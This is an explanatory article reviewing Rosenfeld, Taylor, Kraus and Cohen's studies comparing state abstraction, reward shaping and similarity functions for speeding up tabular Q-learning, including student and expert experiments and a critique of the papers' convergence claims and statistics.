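# Ariel Rosenfeld's studies of how people convey knowledge to reinforcement learning agents

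## The question and the three methods compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. The agent has to work out from the rewards which actions are right, and in a task with many possible situations this can take a very large number of attempts. Programmers therefore often build in some of what they already know about the task, for example that two board positions are practically the same or that moving towards the goal is usually a good idea.

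Ariel Rosenfeld is a computer scientist who did most of this work at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. After earlier research largely on programs that advise people, he studied how people advise programs. With Matthew E. Taylor of Washington State University, Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan and, later, Bar-Ilan's Moshe Cohen, he asked whether programmers can use a method they did not invent to help a learner, and how much effort this takes.

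Researchers had rarely asked this question. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* that papers on such methods usually examine theoretical properties and performance, but not the hours and expertise the designer (the person who programs the knowledge in) needed. The designer is often also the method's inventor, and a method that works very well for its inventor may be of little use to anyone else.

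Rosenfeld, Taylor and Kraus published several versions of the work. *Speeding up Tabular Reinforcement Learning Using State-Action Similarities*, a short abstract presented in May 2017 at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in São Paulo, introduced a new method. It tested the method on three tasks (a simple soccer game, a pursuit game on a grid, and Super Mario) and left the study of human designers for later. A longer workshop paper with the same title that year added an experiment with 16 student programmers. *Leveraging Human Knowledge in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, presented later in 2017 at IJCAI, a general AI conference, put the human designers first and reported on three expert programmers as well as the 16 students.

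Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues published the last and longest version in *The Knowledge Engineering Review* in 2018. They added 32 students, bringing the total to 51 people, and a new condition. The first 16 students had written state abstractions and similarity functions for agents that already contained some reward shaping, but the new students had to write the reward shaping themselves. This let the researchers compare their own method with two others instead of one. Reward shaping was the more serious competitor because it was already popular and had a good record.

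### Tabular Q-learning

All the agents in these studies are variants of tabular Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair, meaning a situation it can be in and an action it can take there. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

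Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and lands in a new state s′. It then corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The quantity in square brackets is the error, δ, which is the estimate from the latest experience minus the entry's value before the update. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

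For example, suppose the entry is 0.2, the move earns no reward, and the best entry in the new state is 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the value estimated from this move is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the error is 0.34. With α = 0.5, the entry rises by 0.17, to 0.37.

Everything else in the table stays as it was, which makes the method slow. Even the toy soccer game, played on an eight-by-eight grid, has about 41,000 state-action pairs. When the agent first scores, only the entry for the final move improves. The entry for the move before it improves the next time the agent passes through, and so on backwards. The agent also has to learn separately, for each square of the pitch, that the ball belongs in the goal. However, plain Q-learning is proven to converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every pair and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way.

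Rosenfeld and his co-authors chose this simple setting because results would also depend on how well each participant designed the network if a neural network replaced the table.

### What the designer writes

In the student experiments, the code for the game and the learner was already in place. Each participant had to supply only one function, whose role depended on the method.

In **state abstraction**, a person supplies a function that turns the full description of a state into a simpler one. In the soccer game, the full description consists of both players' positions and who has the ball. The expert who worked on soccer for Rosenfeld and colleagues reduced this to the agent's distances from its opponent and from the goal. The learner then indexes its table by the simpler description, so all states with the same two distances share entries, and what it learns in one immediately applies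 to the others.

Merging states shrinks the table and can speed up learning a great deal, but the agent must treat merged states as identical. It may then be unable to distinguish an opponent two cells in front of it from one two cells behind it, even with further training, although the two situations require different moves.

**Reward shaping** changes the rewards and doesn't edit the table directly. The designer writes a function F(s, a, s′), and the agent learns from R + F instead of the task's own reward R. Suppose F adds 0.1 for every step towards the opponent's goal. If the table starts full of zeros, an ordinary step without shaping has no reward, so its entry stays at zero. With shaping and a learning rate of 0.5, the entry rises to 0.05 immediately, long before the agent has scored. The idea comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals by rewarding successive approximations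 to the behaviour he wanted. Carelessly chosen extra rewards can teach the agent the wrong behaviour, but a restricted form called potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

**A similarity function** is the designer's rule for how far a lesson about one state-action pair should also count for another. This is the authors' own proposal, under the name SASS, for State Action Similarity Solutions. It extends a technique that Carlos Ribeiro published in 1995, in which an experience in one state also updates neighbouring states. The designer's function σ takes two state-action pairs and returns a number from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (equivalent). After each experience the agent computes the error δ once, for the pair it actually tried, and then updates every pair (s̃, ã) that has some similarity to it:

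Q(s̃, ã) ← Q(s̃, ã) + α σ(s, a, s̃, ã) δ

Suppose all entries are 0, the agent earns a reward of 1, and α = 0.5. The error is 1. The pair that the agent tried has a similarity of 1 to itself, so its entry becomes 0.5. If the designer has given a second pair a similarity of 0.5 to the first, its entry becomes 0.25, even though the agent has never tried it. If σ is 0 between all different pairs, the method is ordinary Q-learning.

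(In the 2017 papers a pair's similarity to itself only had to be greater than 0. The journal article requires it to be exactly 1, so that a pair always learns at the full rate from its own experience.)

Rosenfeld and colleagues motivate the method with constructivism, a psychological theory that people make sense of the world by sorting it into categories, which can overlap, and treating the members of a category as alike. A designer may begin by believing that two state-action pairs have the same value, then decide after watching the agent play that the values are only close. The designer can express this in a similarity function by changing a 1 to a 0.7, but state abstraction has no way to express that two values are close.

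### Kinds of similarity

The authors describe three grounds on which a designer might call two pairs similar.

Representational similarity is based on how the state is described. If both soccer players move one cell down, their relative positions stay the same, and the same action will probably be about as good as before. A designer can make the similarity decrease as the shift gets larger. It is hard to choose a measure of closeness that works everywhere, because a one-cell shift matters much more in front of the goal than in midfield.

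Symmetry similarity covers mirror images and rotations. In the pursuit game, two predators chase a prey on a grid, and a designer may treat a position as similar to the same position rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, provided the action rotates with it. Zinkevich and Balch proved that merging such pairs does not change the best policy when the symmetry is exact. In pursuit, however, the designer can only assume the symmetry, and the assumption fails if, for example, the prey tends to run north, because chasing it north is then a different problem from chasing it east.

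Transition similarity depends on the effects of actions. When Mario stands at the edge of a gap, walking right and running right both drop him into it, so what the agent learns about one action also applies to the other. Using this similarity requires some understanding of how actions affect the game, which may be hard to gain in a complicated environment.

In the IJCAI paper and the journal article, the authors present these as notions they repeatedly found in the participants' code. But the same three already appear in the AAMAS abstract, which includes no participant study, so the scheme probably did not come from the students' work alone.

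### Does the learner still reach the best policy?

In the workshop paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues required that any knowledge a designer adds not leave the agent with a worse solution after training. State abstraction can fail this condition, as the soccer example shows. They argued that similarity functions meet it, or nearly do. According to the workshop paper, if σ never changes, the agent converges to a "near-optimal" policy, and how near depends on how accurate σ is. If σ fades during training until each pair learns only from itself, the agent converges to the optimal policy.

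In the IJCAI paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues merged the two statements into one proposition and dropped the word "near". They therefore claimed that a fixed σ also leads to the optimal policy. They repeated the proposition in the journal article.

This stronger version is false even for a task with one state and two actions, where either action ends the game. The first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. A designer wrongly believes that the two are equivalent and sets σ = 1 in both directions. Both entries start at 0, and the learning rate α is 0.5. When the agent tries the first action, the error is 1 and both entries rise to 0.5. When it then tries the second, the error is −0.5 and both fall to 0.25. Every experience changes the two entries by the same amount, so they stay equal and the agent never learns which action is better, whatever the learning rate and however often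 it tries each action.

The agent can still choose the right action when the two are tied, but the algorithm allows arbitrary starting values. If the second action starts at 0.1 and the first at 0, the gap never closes and the agent always prefers the worthless action. In the journal article, Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that treating two merely similar pairs as one may produce a suboptimal policy. A similarity of 1 in both directions, with equal starting values, treats the two pairs as one.

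To prove the claim, the authors cite two earlier works. One of them, *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999), includes "Q-learning with multistate updates" among the algorithms whose convergence it analyses. Csaba Szepesvári had set out a theorem on such updates in his doctoral thesis, *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Optimal Sequential Decision Making* (1998), which draws on his articles with Littman. The thesis proves that learning with a fixed similarity function converges, but to the solution of a different problem. Each entry ends up as a weighted average over all the states whose updates spread to it, and the weights depend on the similarities and on how often the agent visits each state.

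Such an average can easily favour the wrong action. For example, a designer might declare two states fully similar when action A earns a reward of 1 and action B earns 0 in the first state, but the rewards are reversed in the second. If 60% of the agent's experience comes from the first state, the entries for A settle at 0.6 in both states and those for B at 0.4. The agent will then choose A in both states, which is always wrong in the second.

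Szepesvári also shows that the largest error in any entry is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the distance between the correct table and the nearest table that the averaging would leave unchanged. With the soccer game's discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 20, so a "near-optimal" table can still have large errors. He advises giving high similarity only to states whose true values are close but, as he notes, nobody knows those values in advance. The designer has to guess them, and the strength of the guarantee depends on that guess.

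The other half of the proposition, which he reports from joint work with Ribeiro, is that learning converges to the true optimum if the similarities fade quickly enough.

Another difficulty is that the theorem concerns a different update rule. In Szepesvári's version, each entry moves towards the new target from its own old value. The rule that Rosenfeld and his co-authors print adjusts each similar entry using the error of the pair that the agent actually tried. They explain the update "as if the real experience was actually" that of the similar pair, but the formula does this only when the two entries are equal. Suppose the similar entry is already correct at 1, the entry for the pair just tried is still 0, and the reward is 1. With α = σ = 0.5, the printed rule raises the correct entry to 1.25, whereas Szepesvári's rule would leave it at 1.

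His theorem also covers only updates spread between states, not between actions, and it assumes that how the agent samples the task does not depend on its current estimates. But the agents in these studies choose their moves using the current estimates in their table.

The printed rule does have one advantage. Once every entry is correct, the errors average out to zero and there is nothing left to spread, so the correct table is a resting point. In the task with two actions, a similarity of 0.5 in place of 1 lets the agent settle on the right values, given a suitable learning rate. The problem is that the agent may never get there. Consider three actions in a row, worth 1, 0 and 1, and a designer who sets σ = 1 between neighbours and 0 between the two ends. The agent tries left, right and middle in turn, with α = 0.5:

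| After round | Left (worth 1) | Middle (worth 0) | Right (worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.63 | 1.00 | −0.63 |
| 4 | −1.13 | 1.31 | −1.13 |

The entries for the good actions fall, the entry for the bad one rises, and the gap keeps growing. The entries drift apart without limit even if all three actions are worth 1, in which case both declared similarities are exactly right. With similarities below about 0.71 and a small learning rate, the same three entries converge to the correct values. So the printed rule can do better than "near-optimal" or much worse, depending on the whole pattern of similarities, and a designer who checks them one pair at a time could miss the problem.

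Similarity functions may still be useful in practice, where training stops after a limited number of games and a faster start may matter more than a guarantee about unlimited training. The lack of such a guarantee does matter in a comparison with potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged however poor the designer's hints are. The similarity functions in these papers take two state-action pairs and no measure of time, so a mistaken one does not weaken as the agent gains experience.

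## Controlled experiments with 48 students

### The three tasks

The students worked on three games of very different sizes. The smallest is the soccer game, with about 41,000 state-action pairs. Two players each choose to step in one of four directions or stand still, and the program carries out the two choices in random order. A player with the ball loses it by trying to step into the other's cell. The first goal ends the game, giving the scorer 1 point and the other player −1. The learner's opponent follows fixed rules. When it has the ball, it avoids the learner and heads for the goal. Otherwise, it chases the learner.

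Pursuit takes place on a 20-by-20 grid, and the two predators earn a reward of 1 when either lands on the prey's cell. The state consists only of each predator's horizontal and vertical distance from the prey. Each of these four numbers can take 39 values, and combining them with the available actions gives about 46 million state-action pairs.

Mario is a far larger task again, with more than 100 billion state-action pairs, although many of the states never occur in play. The set-up comes from the 2016 paper *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Suay, Brys and colleagues described the game to their learners with 27 variables. These record, for example, whether Mario can jump, which nearby cells contain enemies and whether an obstacle stands to his right. He has twelve actions, which combine moving left, right or neither way with the options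 to jump and run. He gets 1,024 points for finishing a level and 16 for a coin, and loses 512 when he dies. Every game uses a newly generated level.

Even this huge table uses a simplified description that specialists designed, and Rosenfeld and colleagues did not test a learner without it. The Mario students therefore had to improve on a benchmark agent that already contained much human knowledge. In both Pursuit and Mario, the learners also used eligibility traces, a standard addition that passes part of each correction back to the pairs the agent recently visited.

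### How the sessions worked

Experiment 1 had 16 graduate students, all specialising in AI, who had heard roughly two lectures on reinforcement learning and had no significant practice in it. They worked on soccer, once with state abstraction and once with a similarity function. Experiment 2 had 32 other students, a mix of advanced undergraduates and beginning graduates. The researchers randomly assigned 16 to Pursuit and 16 to Mario. These students also wrote a reward-shaping function, so they came to three sessions instead of two.

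Each student used every method, in sessions a week apart, and the researchers varied which method came first. In each session, students had 45 minutes in the laboratory to write the one function. The researchers would have preferred no time limit, but Experiment 1 already took about three hours of each student's time. Rosenfeld and colleagues thought 45 minutes reasonable because their soccer expert had needed less than 30. They kept the same limit for the two harder games.

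Students could test their agents as often as they liked and compare the results with a report on the benchmark agent. In soccer, a test consisted of 1,000 training games. After every 50 games, the agent paused learning and played 10,000 more games to measure its win rate. The whole test usually took a few seconds. The assignment was to beat the benchmark agent on either the training score (average performance throughout training) or the final score (performance after training).

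Students could always have matched the benchmark agent by contributing nothing. An abstraction that leaves every state unchanged, a similarity of 0 between all different pairs, or an extra reward of 0 would each make the learner identical to the benchmark agent. So when an agent did clearly worse than the benchmark, its designer had added something harmful.

### Soccer: similarity against abstraction

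| | Similarity | Abstraction | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate during training | 68.2% | 42.7% | 60.8% |
| Win rate after training | 74.5% | 47.7% | 72.5% |
| Agents better than the benchmark during training | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 | – |
| Agents that matched or beat it after training | 13 of 16 | 0 of 16 | – |

The students did much better with similarity functions than with state abstraction. Each of the 16 wrote a similarity agent that beat their own abstraction agent on both scores and was ahead from the 150th game onwards.

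The similarity functions mainly made learning faster. Compared with the benchmark, they raised the average win rate by 7.4 percentage points during training but by only 2 points at the end. Four students wrote functions that slowed learning, and their agents averaged 56.9% during training and 61.5% at the end. The other twelve students' agents must have averaged about 72% and 79%. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the four failures as not considerably worse than the benchmark. That is fair for the training score, but the four agents' final win rate was 11 points below the benchmark, which is a large loss compared with the average gain of 2.

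The abstraction agents finished 25 points behind the benchmark. The students may have merged states that call for different moves, which would explain the gap.

The researchers read the code to identify the kinds of similarity the students had in mind. Eight students used representational similarity, mostly by shifting one or both players across the grid and lowering the similarity as the shift grew. Seven used symmetry, and all of them mirrored the state and the action across a horizontal line through the middle of the pitch. Some also mirrored across a vertical line and switched which player had the ball.

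Two students tried transition similarity in a more strategic form. For instance, they treated moving towards the opponent while defending as similar wherever the players stood. Neither version helped on its own. Four students combined more than one kind, including the designers of the two best agents, who both used representational similarity together with symmetry. (These counts leave at least three of the 16 functions outside the authors' scheme.)

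Rosenfeld and colleagues also added their own shaping to all of these agents to keep the tests short. It was potential-based and rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal when it had the ball and towards the opponent when it did not. The benchmark agent probably had it too, because in the workshop paper the authors report using basic shaping "under all conditions". If it did not, part of the similarity agents' lead over the benchmark would be due to the researchers' shaping rather than the students' functions, but the comparison between similarity and abstraction would still be fair.

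### Pursuit: students write the shaping themselves

After the Experiment 2 sessions, the researchers built a fourth kind of agent by combining each student's shaping function and similarity function in one learner. The students had written the two functions separately and did not know the researchers would combine them.

The score in Pursuit is the number of turns the predators need to catch the prey, so lower is better. A test ran for 100,000 games and took no more than a few seconds for most agents.

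| | Similarity | Abstraction | Shaping | Combined | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training score (turns) | 110.07 | 131.70 | 44.66 | 37.28 | 143.97 |
| Final score (turns) | 33.03 | 54.93 | 25.47 | 28.59 | 36.08 |
| Agents with a better training score than the benchmark | 14 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 | – |
| Agents that matched or beat its final score | 12 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 | – |
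| Agents that succeeded on at least one score | 14 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 | – |

Similarity again did better than abstraction, but shaping did far better than either. Shaping cut the average number of turns during training by more than two-thirds, and 13 of the 16 students wrote a shaping agent that beat their own similarity agent on this measure.

Fourteen of the 16 students rewarded a predator for moving towards the prey and discouraged every other move. The other two also rewarded the predators for keeping apart, so that they would not get in each other's way, with mixed results. The common approach worked so well because a shaping function can directly reward the agent for approaching the prey. A similarity function only identifies which situations are alike, so the agent still has to discover what to do in them. In soccer, the researchers had already supplied a more direct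 hint, like those given through shaping.

The students' similarity functions also changed with the task. Nine of the 16 used transition similarity, treating all pairs that should lead to the same state as similar. Five used symmetry, mostly rotations. Only one used representational similarity, which had been the most common choice in soccer. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the less obvious description of the state may have discouraged students from using it. The description also left students less to add, because it records only distances from the prey. Shifting all three animals together doesn't change those distances, so the learner already treats the shifted positions as the same state.

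The combined agents had the best average training score, 16.5% lower than shaping alone, but after training they were slightly worse than shaping alone, at 28.59 turns against 25.47. The combined agent had the best training score of the four agents for seven students, and the shaping agent did for another seven. Shaping had the best final score for eight students and the combination for five.

The combined agents' results depended almost entirely on the shaping. Across students, the correlation between the scores of the shaping agent and the combined agent was 0.96, while between the similarity agent and the combined agent it was only about 0.2. The correlation between the similarity and shaping agents was just as low, so a student who did well with one method did not reliably do well with the other. (With 16 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.)

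Some of the reported figures are unreliable. Rosenfeld and colleagues write that at the end of training the combined agent beat both of its components for ten students. But the combined agent performed best for only five students and abstraction for two, so the combined agent could have beaten both of its components for at most seven.

They also report that only nine of 128 agents, or 7%, were flawed, meaning they beat the benchmark agent on neither score. These were two similarity agents, five abstraction agents, one shaping agent and one combined agent. But 128 is the total for Pursuit and Mario together. Pursuit alone had 64 agents, so nine flawed agents would be 14%. The success counts in the table above imply a second flawed combined agent, which makes ten, or 16%.

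According to the authors, the flawed agents in Pursuit did between 4 and 120 times worse than the benchmark. This does not fit the reported averages. Five abstraction agents that each needed at least four times the benchmark's 144 turns would alone bring the average for all 16 to at least 180, but the reported average is 131.70. The authors seem to have left the flawed agents out of the averages without saying so.

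If they did, the averages show only how well each method does when a student's function works. If each flawed agent did exactly four times worse than the benchmark, the mildest case, the average training score for similarity would rise from 110 to about 168 turns, which is worse than the benchmark. Shaping would still be well ahead of the benchmark at about 78. The combined agents would average about 71 with one failure and 105 with two, so it is unclear whether they would still beat shaping.

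### Mario: most agents did worse than the benchmark

In Mario, 34 of the 48 agents that students submitted were flawed: 13 of the 16 similarity agents, 11 of the shaping agents and 10 of the abstraction agents. On average, every kind of agent, including the combined ones, fell behind the benchmark. The only significant result in favour of any method was the similarity agents' lead over the benchmark for the first 400 of the 7,500 training games.

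Rosenfeld and colleagues think the main cause was lack of time. The students said they understood the assignment and could have done much better with more time. Mario is more complicated than the other games, so useful rules take longer to think of and program. Each test also took up to half a minute.

The slowness of the tests is a weak part of this explanation, because by the authors' estimate students spent only a few of their 45 minutes waiting for results. The number of games in each test may have mattered more. When Suay and colleagues trained a learner without extra guidance on the same version of Mario, it needed about 11,000 games to overtake a human player who averaged 1,224 points. The students' tests stopped at 7,500 games, so their final scores came from agents that were probably still improving.

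Lack of time also doesn't easily explain why so many agents did worse than the benchmark, since a student who ran out of time could have submitted a function that did nothing. Some of the 34 may have fallen short only slightly, or by chance, but on average the students' contributions made the agents worse.

Another possibility is that simple hints fail in complex tasks. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that rewarding Mario for moving right, towards the princess, does not work well because he also has to avoid enemies and gaps. In Pursuit, the equivalent hint was nearly all the agent needed. Suay and colleagues had already warned that writing a shaping function from knowledge of the task becomes infeasible as the number of state variables grows.

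They preferred to derive the extra rewards from recordings of a person playing. Their best method overtook the human player after about 4,000 games, so good guidance can make a difference within the 7,500 games that the students had. But even specialists' methods did not reliably help in this game. Two older methods that also used the recordings ended with lower average scores than the learner without guidance (867 and 1,268 points against 1,410), although statistical tests did not clearly establish a difference.

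Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) also found evidence that people without special knowledge can help Mario. In *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, they asked people to watch an agent's first five games and press a key whenever it did something good. A program turned the key presses into potential-based shaping, and the agent then played another 95 games without advice. Agents with non-expert advisers, who pressed the key only about 45 times per trial, averaged 677 points, compared with 470 for agents without advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues used a different learner and far fewer games, so the scores aren't comparable with the students'. But their advisers had an easier job, because they only had to recognise a good move, whereas the students had to write a rule that would hold in every situation the agent might meet.

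The expert programmer who worked on Mario for Rosenfeld and colleagues had no time limit and spent about two hours on his shaping agent, which supports the view that 45 minutes was too short. But his shaping function contained only two basic ideas, that moving right is better than moving left and that Mario should not get too close to enemies and obstacles, and his best version was the first or second he tried. Both facts count against that view. A simple hint can therefore work in Mario if it takes the dangers into account, at least for an experienced programmer whose agents train for 200,000 games.

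Time and complexity probably both contributed, but the experiment cannot separate their effects because every student had the same 45 minutes. Giving one group three hours, or a faster version of the game, would have helped to separate them. A description of what the Mario students wrote would also have helped, but the paper includes one only for soccer and Pursuit.

### What the design can show

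Because each student used every method, differences in ability between students cannot explain why one method did better than another within a task. The soccer comparison between similarity and abstraction is therefore convincing despite the small number of students. In Pursuit, 12 of 16 students did better with similarity than with abstraction during training.

Comparisons between soccer and the other two games are much weaker because the researchers changed several things at once. The students in Experiment 2 were different people, worked in Java instead of Python, learned about the task from an interactive presentation instead of an hour's tutorial with Rosenfeld, and got no ready-made shaping. If a method did better or worse in Pursuit than in soccer, the difference could be due to the game or to any of these other changes.

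The results also describe what students of AI can do in 45 minutes when someone else has built the learner. They don't show how good each method could become if someone spent a week improving a function, and they don't cover people who can't program.

Adding shaping as a condition changed the main conclusion. After Experiment 1, Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that designers made better use of their knowledge with similarity functions than with state abstraction. The soccer results support this, but the "similarity" agents in that experiment also used the researchers' own shaping. The experiment did not test whether students would do better by writing shaping functions themselves. In Pursuit, students did much better with shaping functions than with similarity functions.

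In the journal article, Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore describe reward shaping as the most natural method for most designers, and present similarity functions mainly as an addition to it. But they overstate the results when they call the combination "consistently superior" to any single method. In Pursuit, shaping alone had the better average final score, and in Mario the students' combined agents did worse than an agent that had no help from the students.

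## What the students reported and what three experts did

Whether a method is natural depends on its users as well as on their agents' scores, so Rosenfeld and colleagues gave the students questionnaires after every session. They also interviewed three expert programmers who had built agents without a time limit.

### Workload and opinions

The main questionnaire was the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate aspects of a task, such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration, from 0 to 100. Higher scores mean a heavier load. The index began in aviation, and Hart's (2006) survey of 550 studies, *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found that its use had spread far beyond that field.

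In soccer, the workload scores for similarity functions and state abstraction did not differ significantly (p = 0.2282). If the two methods were equally demanding, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 23% of such experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues thought they would need many more participants to get a significant result. They also used a one-way analysis of variance, which in its usual form treats the scores as coming from separate groups of people, but every student had rated both methods. Comparing each student's two scores would probably have been more sensitive to a difference.

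In the workshop paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues had concluded from the same experiment that similarity functions "can reduce the engineering effort of human designers". The students wrote better agents with similarity functions in the same 45 minutes, but the workload scores don't show that the work felt easier.

In Pursuit, the sixteen students reported a higher overall workload with similarity functions than with either of the other methods, and this time the difference was significant. In Experiment 2, the students also used a 10-point scale to rate nine statements written by the researchers, four of which the journal article covers. The table gives the main averages from both questionnaires. For complexity, 10 means simple, so the lowest number marks the hardest task.

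| | Similarity | Abstraction | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit: mental demand (0–100) | 71.25 | 59.68 | 44.37 |
| Pursuit: time pressure (0–100) | 74.37 | 43.43 | 38.43 |
| Pursuit: complexity (10 = simple) | 5.6 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Pursuit: agent would improve with more time (1–10) | 6.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Pursuit: method suits the task (1–10) | 5.7 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Mario: frustration (0–100) | 40.62 | 54.1 | 55.63 |
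| Mario: complexity (10 = simple) | 7.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Mario: method suits the task (1–10) | 8.3 | 6.4 | 4.7 |

Similarity differs significantly from both abstraction and shaping in every row. Abstraction and shaping differ significantly from each other only on mental demand in Pursuit and on suitability in Mario.

All the Pursuit sessions lasted 45 minutes, so the extra time pressure must have come from the work itself. The students seem to have regarded the similarity functions they handed in as unfinished, since they thought more time would have improved those agents the most. They did not feel this way about shaping, perhaps because nearly all of them had used the same simple idea, rewarding moves towards the prey.

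The ratings reversed in Mario, where students found similarity the simplest and least frustrating method and the best suited to the game, although 13 of their 16 similarity agents failed to beat the benchmark agent on either score. The researchers had assigned students to the two games at random, so the reversal is probably due more to differences between the games than to differences between the students.

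It is less clear why the students liked a method that was failing. They could compare their agents with the benchmark at any time, so most of them presumably knew it was failing. A good start may have impressed them. The results appeared as a graph of the average score in each batch of 100 games, and the similarity agents were ahead of the benchmark for the first four batches. The students may also have been judging what the method could do with more time. They gave an average of 6.2 when asked how much their agents would improve, with no significant difference between methods. Or it may have been easier to think of a plausible similarity in Mario than a plausible reward. All three methods mostly failed there, so the students had no successful method to compare similarity with.

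In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the rewards for a simulated moon landing. Those who saw a running score for how well their rewards matched an expert's preferences reported about 30% less workload and produced more successful agents than those who didn't.

### Is shaping the most natural method?

In the journal article's abstract, Rosenfeld and colleagues describe shaping as apparently "the most natural method" for most designers, expert or not. They state more strongly in the conclusions that both groups reported it to be the most suitable and intuitive technique.

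The students' ratings do not support this. In Pursuit, students rated abstraction slightly more suitable than shaping. In Mario, they rated shaping lowest. The soccer students never wrote a shaping function, so no group of students put shaping first. The authors' comments on the separate games also disagree with their abstract. They describe abstraction and shaping as the more natural methods for Pursuit under the time limit, and similarity as the most natural for Mario.

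None of the four published questions was about how natural a method felt, so the authors had to infer it from other answers. The best evidence that shaping felt natural is its mental demand in Pursuit, which was significantly lower than that of both abstraction and similarity. Also, 14 of 16 students independently came up with the same shaping idea, which suggests that it came easily to them. But Pursuit is only one game, and it is obvious what to reward in it.

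The Pursuit students found abstraction simple and suitable, yet only four of the 16 wrote an abstraction agent with a better training score than the benchmark. The case for shaping over abstraction therefore rests mainly on how well the agents performed. Performance is a good reason to recommend a method, but it doesn't show that designers find the method natural. The rest of the support comes from the experts, who did not all agree.

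### The three experts

The experts were programmers in their twenties with experience in reinforcement learning. Two had master's degrees in computer science and the third was finishing his. Each worked on one game, on his own computer, and kept track of his time. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked each for a basic agent, one agent for each of the three methods, and an agent that combined shaping and similarity.

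| | Soccer | Pursuit | Mario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the similarity agent | about 30 minutes | about 3 hours | about 2.5 hours |
| Time on the shaping agent | about 30 minutes | about 3 hours | about 2 hours |
| Extra time for the combined agent | a few minutes | about 1 hour | a few minutes |
| Origin of the abstraction | the expert | an earlier paper | an earlier paper |
| Best agent | combined | combined | shaping, with combined almost level |

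The soccer expert, a scientific programmer at an Israeli university, based his similarity function on two ideas that many students also had: shifting the players across the grid and mirroring the pitch. His shaping function gave the same hints as the one the researchers had built into the students' soccer agents. The shaping agent led the similarity agent until about the 950th of 2,000 training games, when the similarity agent overtook it. The combined agent was ahead of both from the first test onwards, so here the two kinds of knowledge did complement each other.

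He found similarities hard to implement and relied mostly on trial and error. Abstraction let him translate his knowledge into code easily, and he thought it was closest to how people make decisions, giving the example of a driver at a junction who ignores almost everything except the colour of the traffic light. But his abstraction agent was the worst of his three single-method agents. He considered shaping the most time-efficient way to speed up learning and would try it first in future, with similarities as a "second-line" step. This is the clearest endorsement of shaping in the study.

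In Pursuit, the expert was a senior programmer who had worked on reinforcement learning for his master's project. His similarity function used rotations, mirror images and pairs of moves that should lead to the same position. His shaping function followed the same idea as most of the students', but his rewards were only plus or minus 10⁻²².

A designer can still use such a tiny reward to guide the agent's early choices, with little risk of distorting what it learns later. If the table starts full of zeros, any difference between two entries is enough to make the agent prefer one move to another. Once the predators have caught the prey and the reward of 1 starts to spread through the table, the tiny reward is far too small to outweigh it. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 10⁻²² to 0.5 leaves the number unchanged.

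The expert tried about a dozen shaping functions, and the first was the best. He built his similarity function by adding one idea at a time, testing it and refining it if necessary. When he combined the two methods, he had to remove the rotations he had used in his similarity agent because they made the combined agent worse. The resulting agent learned significantly faster than all the others. This suggests that pieces of knowledge shouldn't be judged separately, since a similarity that suits one learner may harm another.

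In the interview, he said that all the methods were easy to use in Pursuit and took similar effort, and that similarity was the most appropriate. When the interviewer pointed out that his shaping agent had done better than his similarity agent, he said that both methods were the most appropriate. He had therefore first preferred the method that performed worse, and his revised answer is weak evidence for shaping because he gave it only after hearing the scores.

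The Mario expert led a software development team and had more than ten years of programming experience. His similarity function treated walking and running in the same direction as similar. It also ignored whether Mario could jump or shoot when the action involved neither, and it mirrored the scene across a horizontal line through Mario. He spent much of his time on the code that turned one complicated state description into another.

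His shaping function was the simple one described earlier, which favoured moving right and keeping away from enemies and obstacles. The more time he spent trying to improve it, the worse it became, whereas adding similarities kept speeding up learning. The article doesn't describe the shaping functions he discarded, so readers can't tell whether the extra rewards conflicted with each other, led Mario away from finishing the level or failed for some other reason. But two of the three experts found that their first or second shaping function was the best and that further work on similarities helped.

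Combining the methods hardly helped in Mario. The shaping agent led for the first five batches of 10,000 games, and then the combined agent caught up. The expert still thought the combination was the most suitable approach for the game.

The experts' opinions only partly support shaping. The soccer expert would try it first, the Pursuit expert rated it equal to similarity, and the Mario expert preferred to use both.

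### The cost of adding similarities

Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the combination as requiring minimal extra effort, which is true if both functions are already written. Joining them took two of the experts only a few minutes. A designer who starts with nothing has to write both. For Pursuit, this took about seven hours in total, compared with three for shaping alone. For Mario, it took about four and a half hours instead of two and brought almost no improvement. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusions that writing both methods adds some work.

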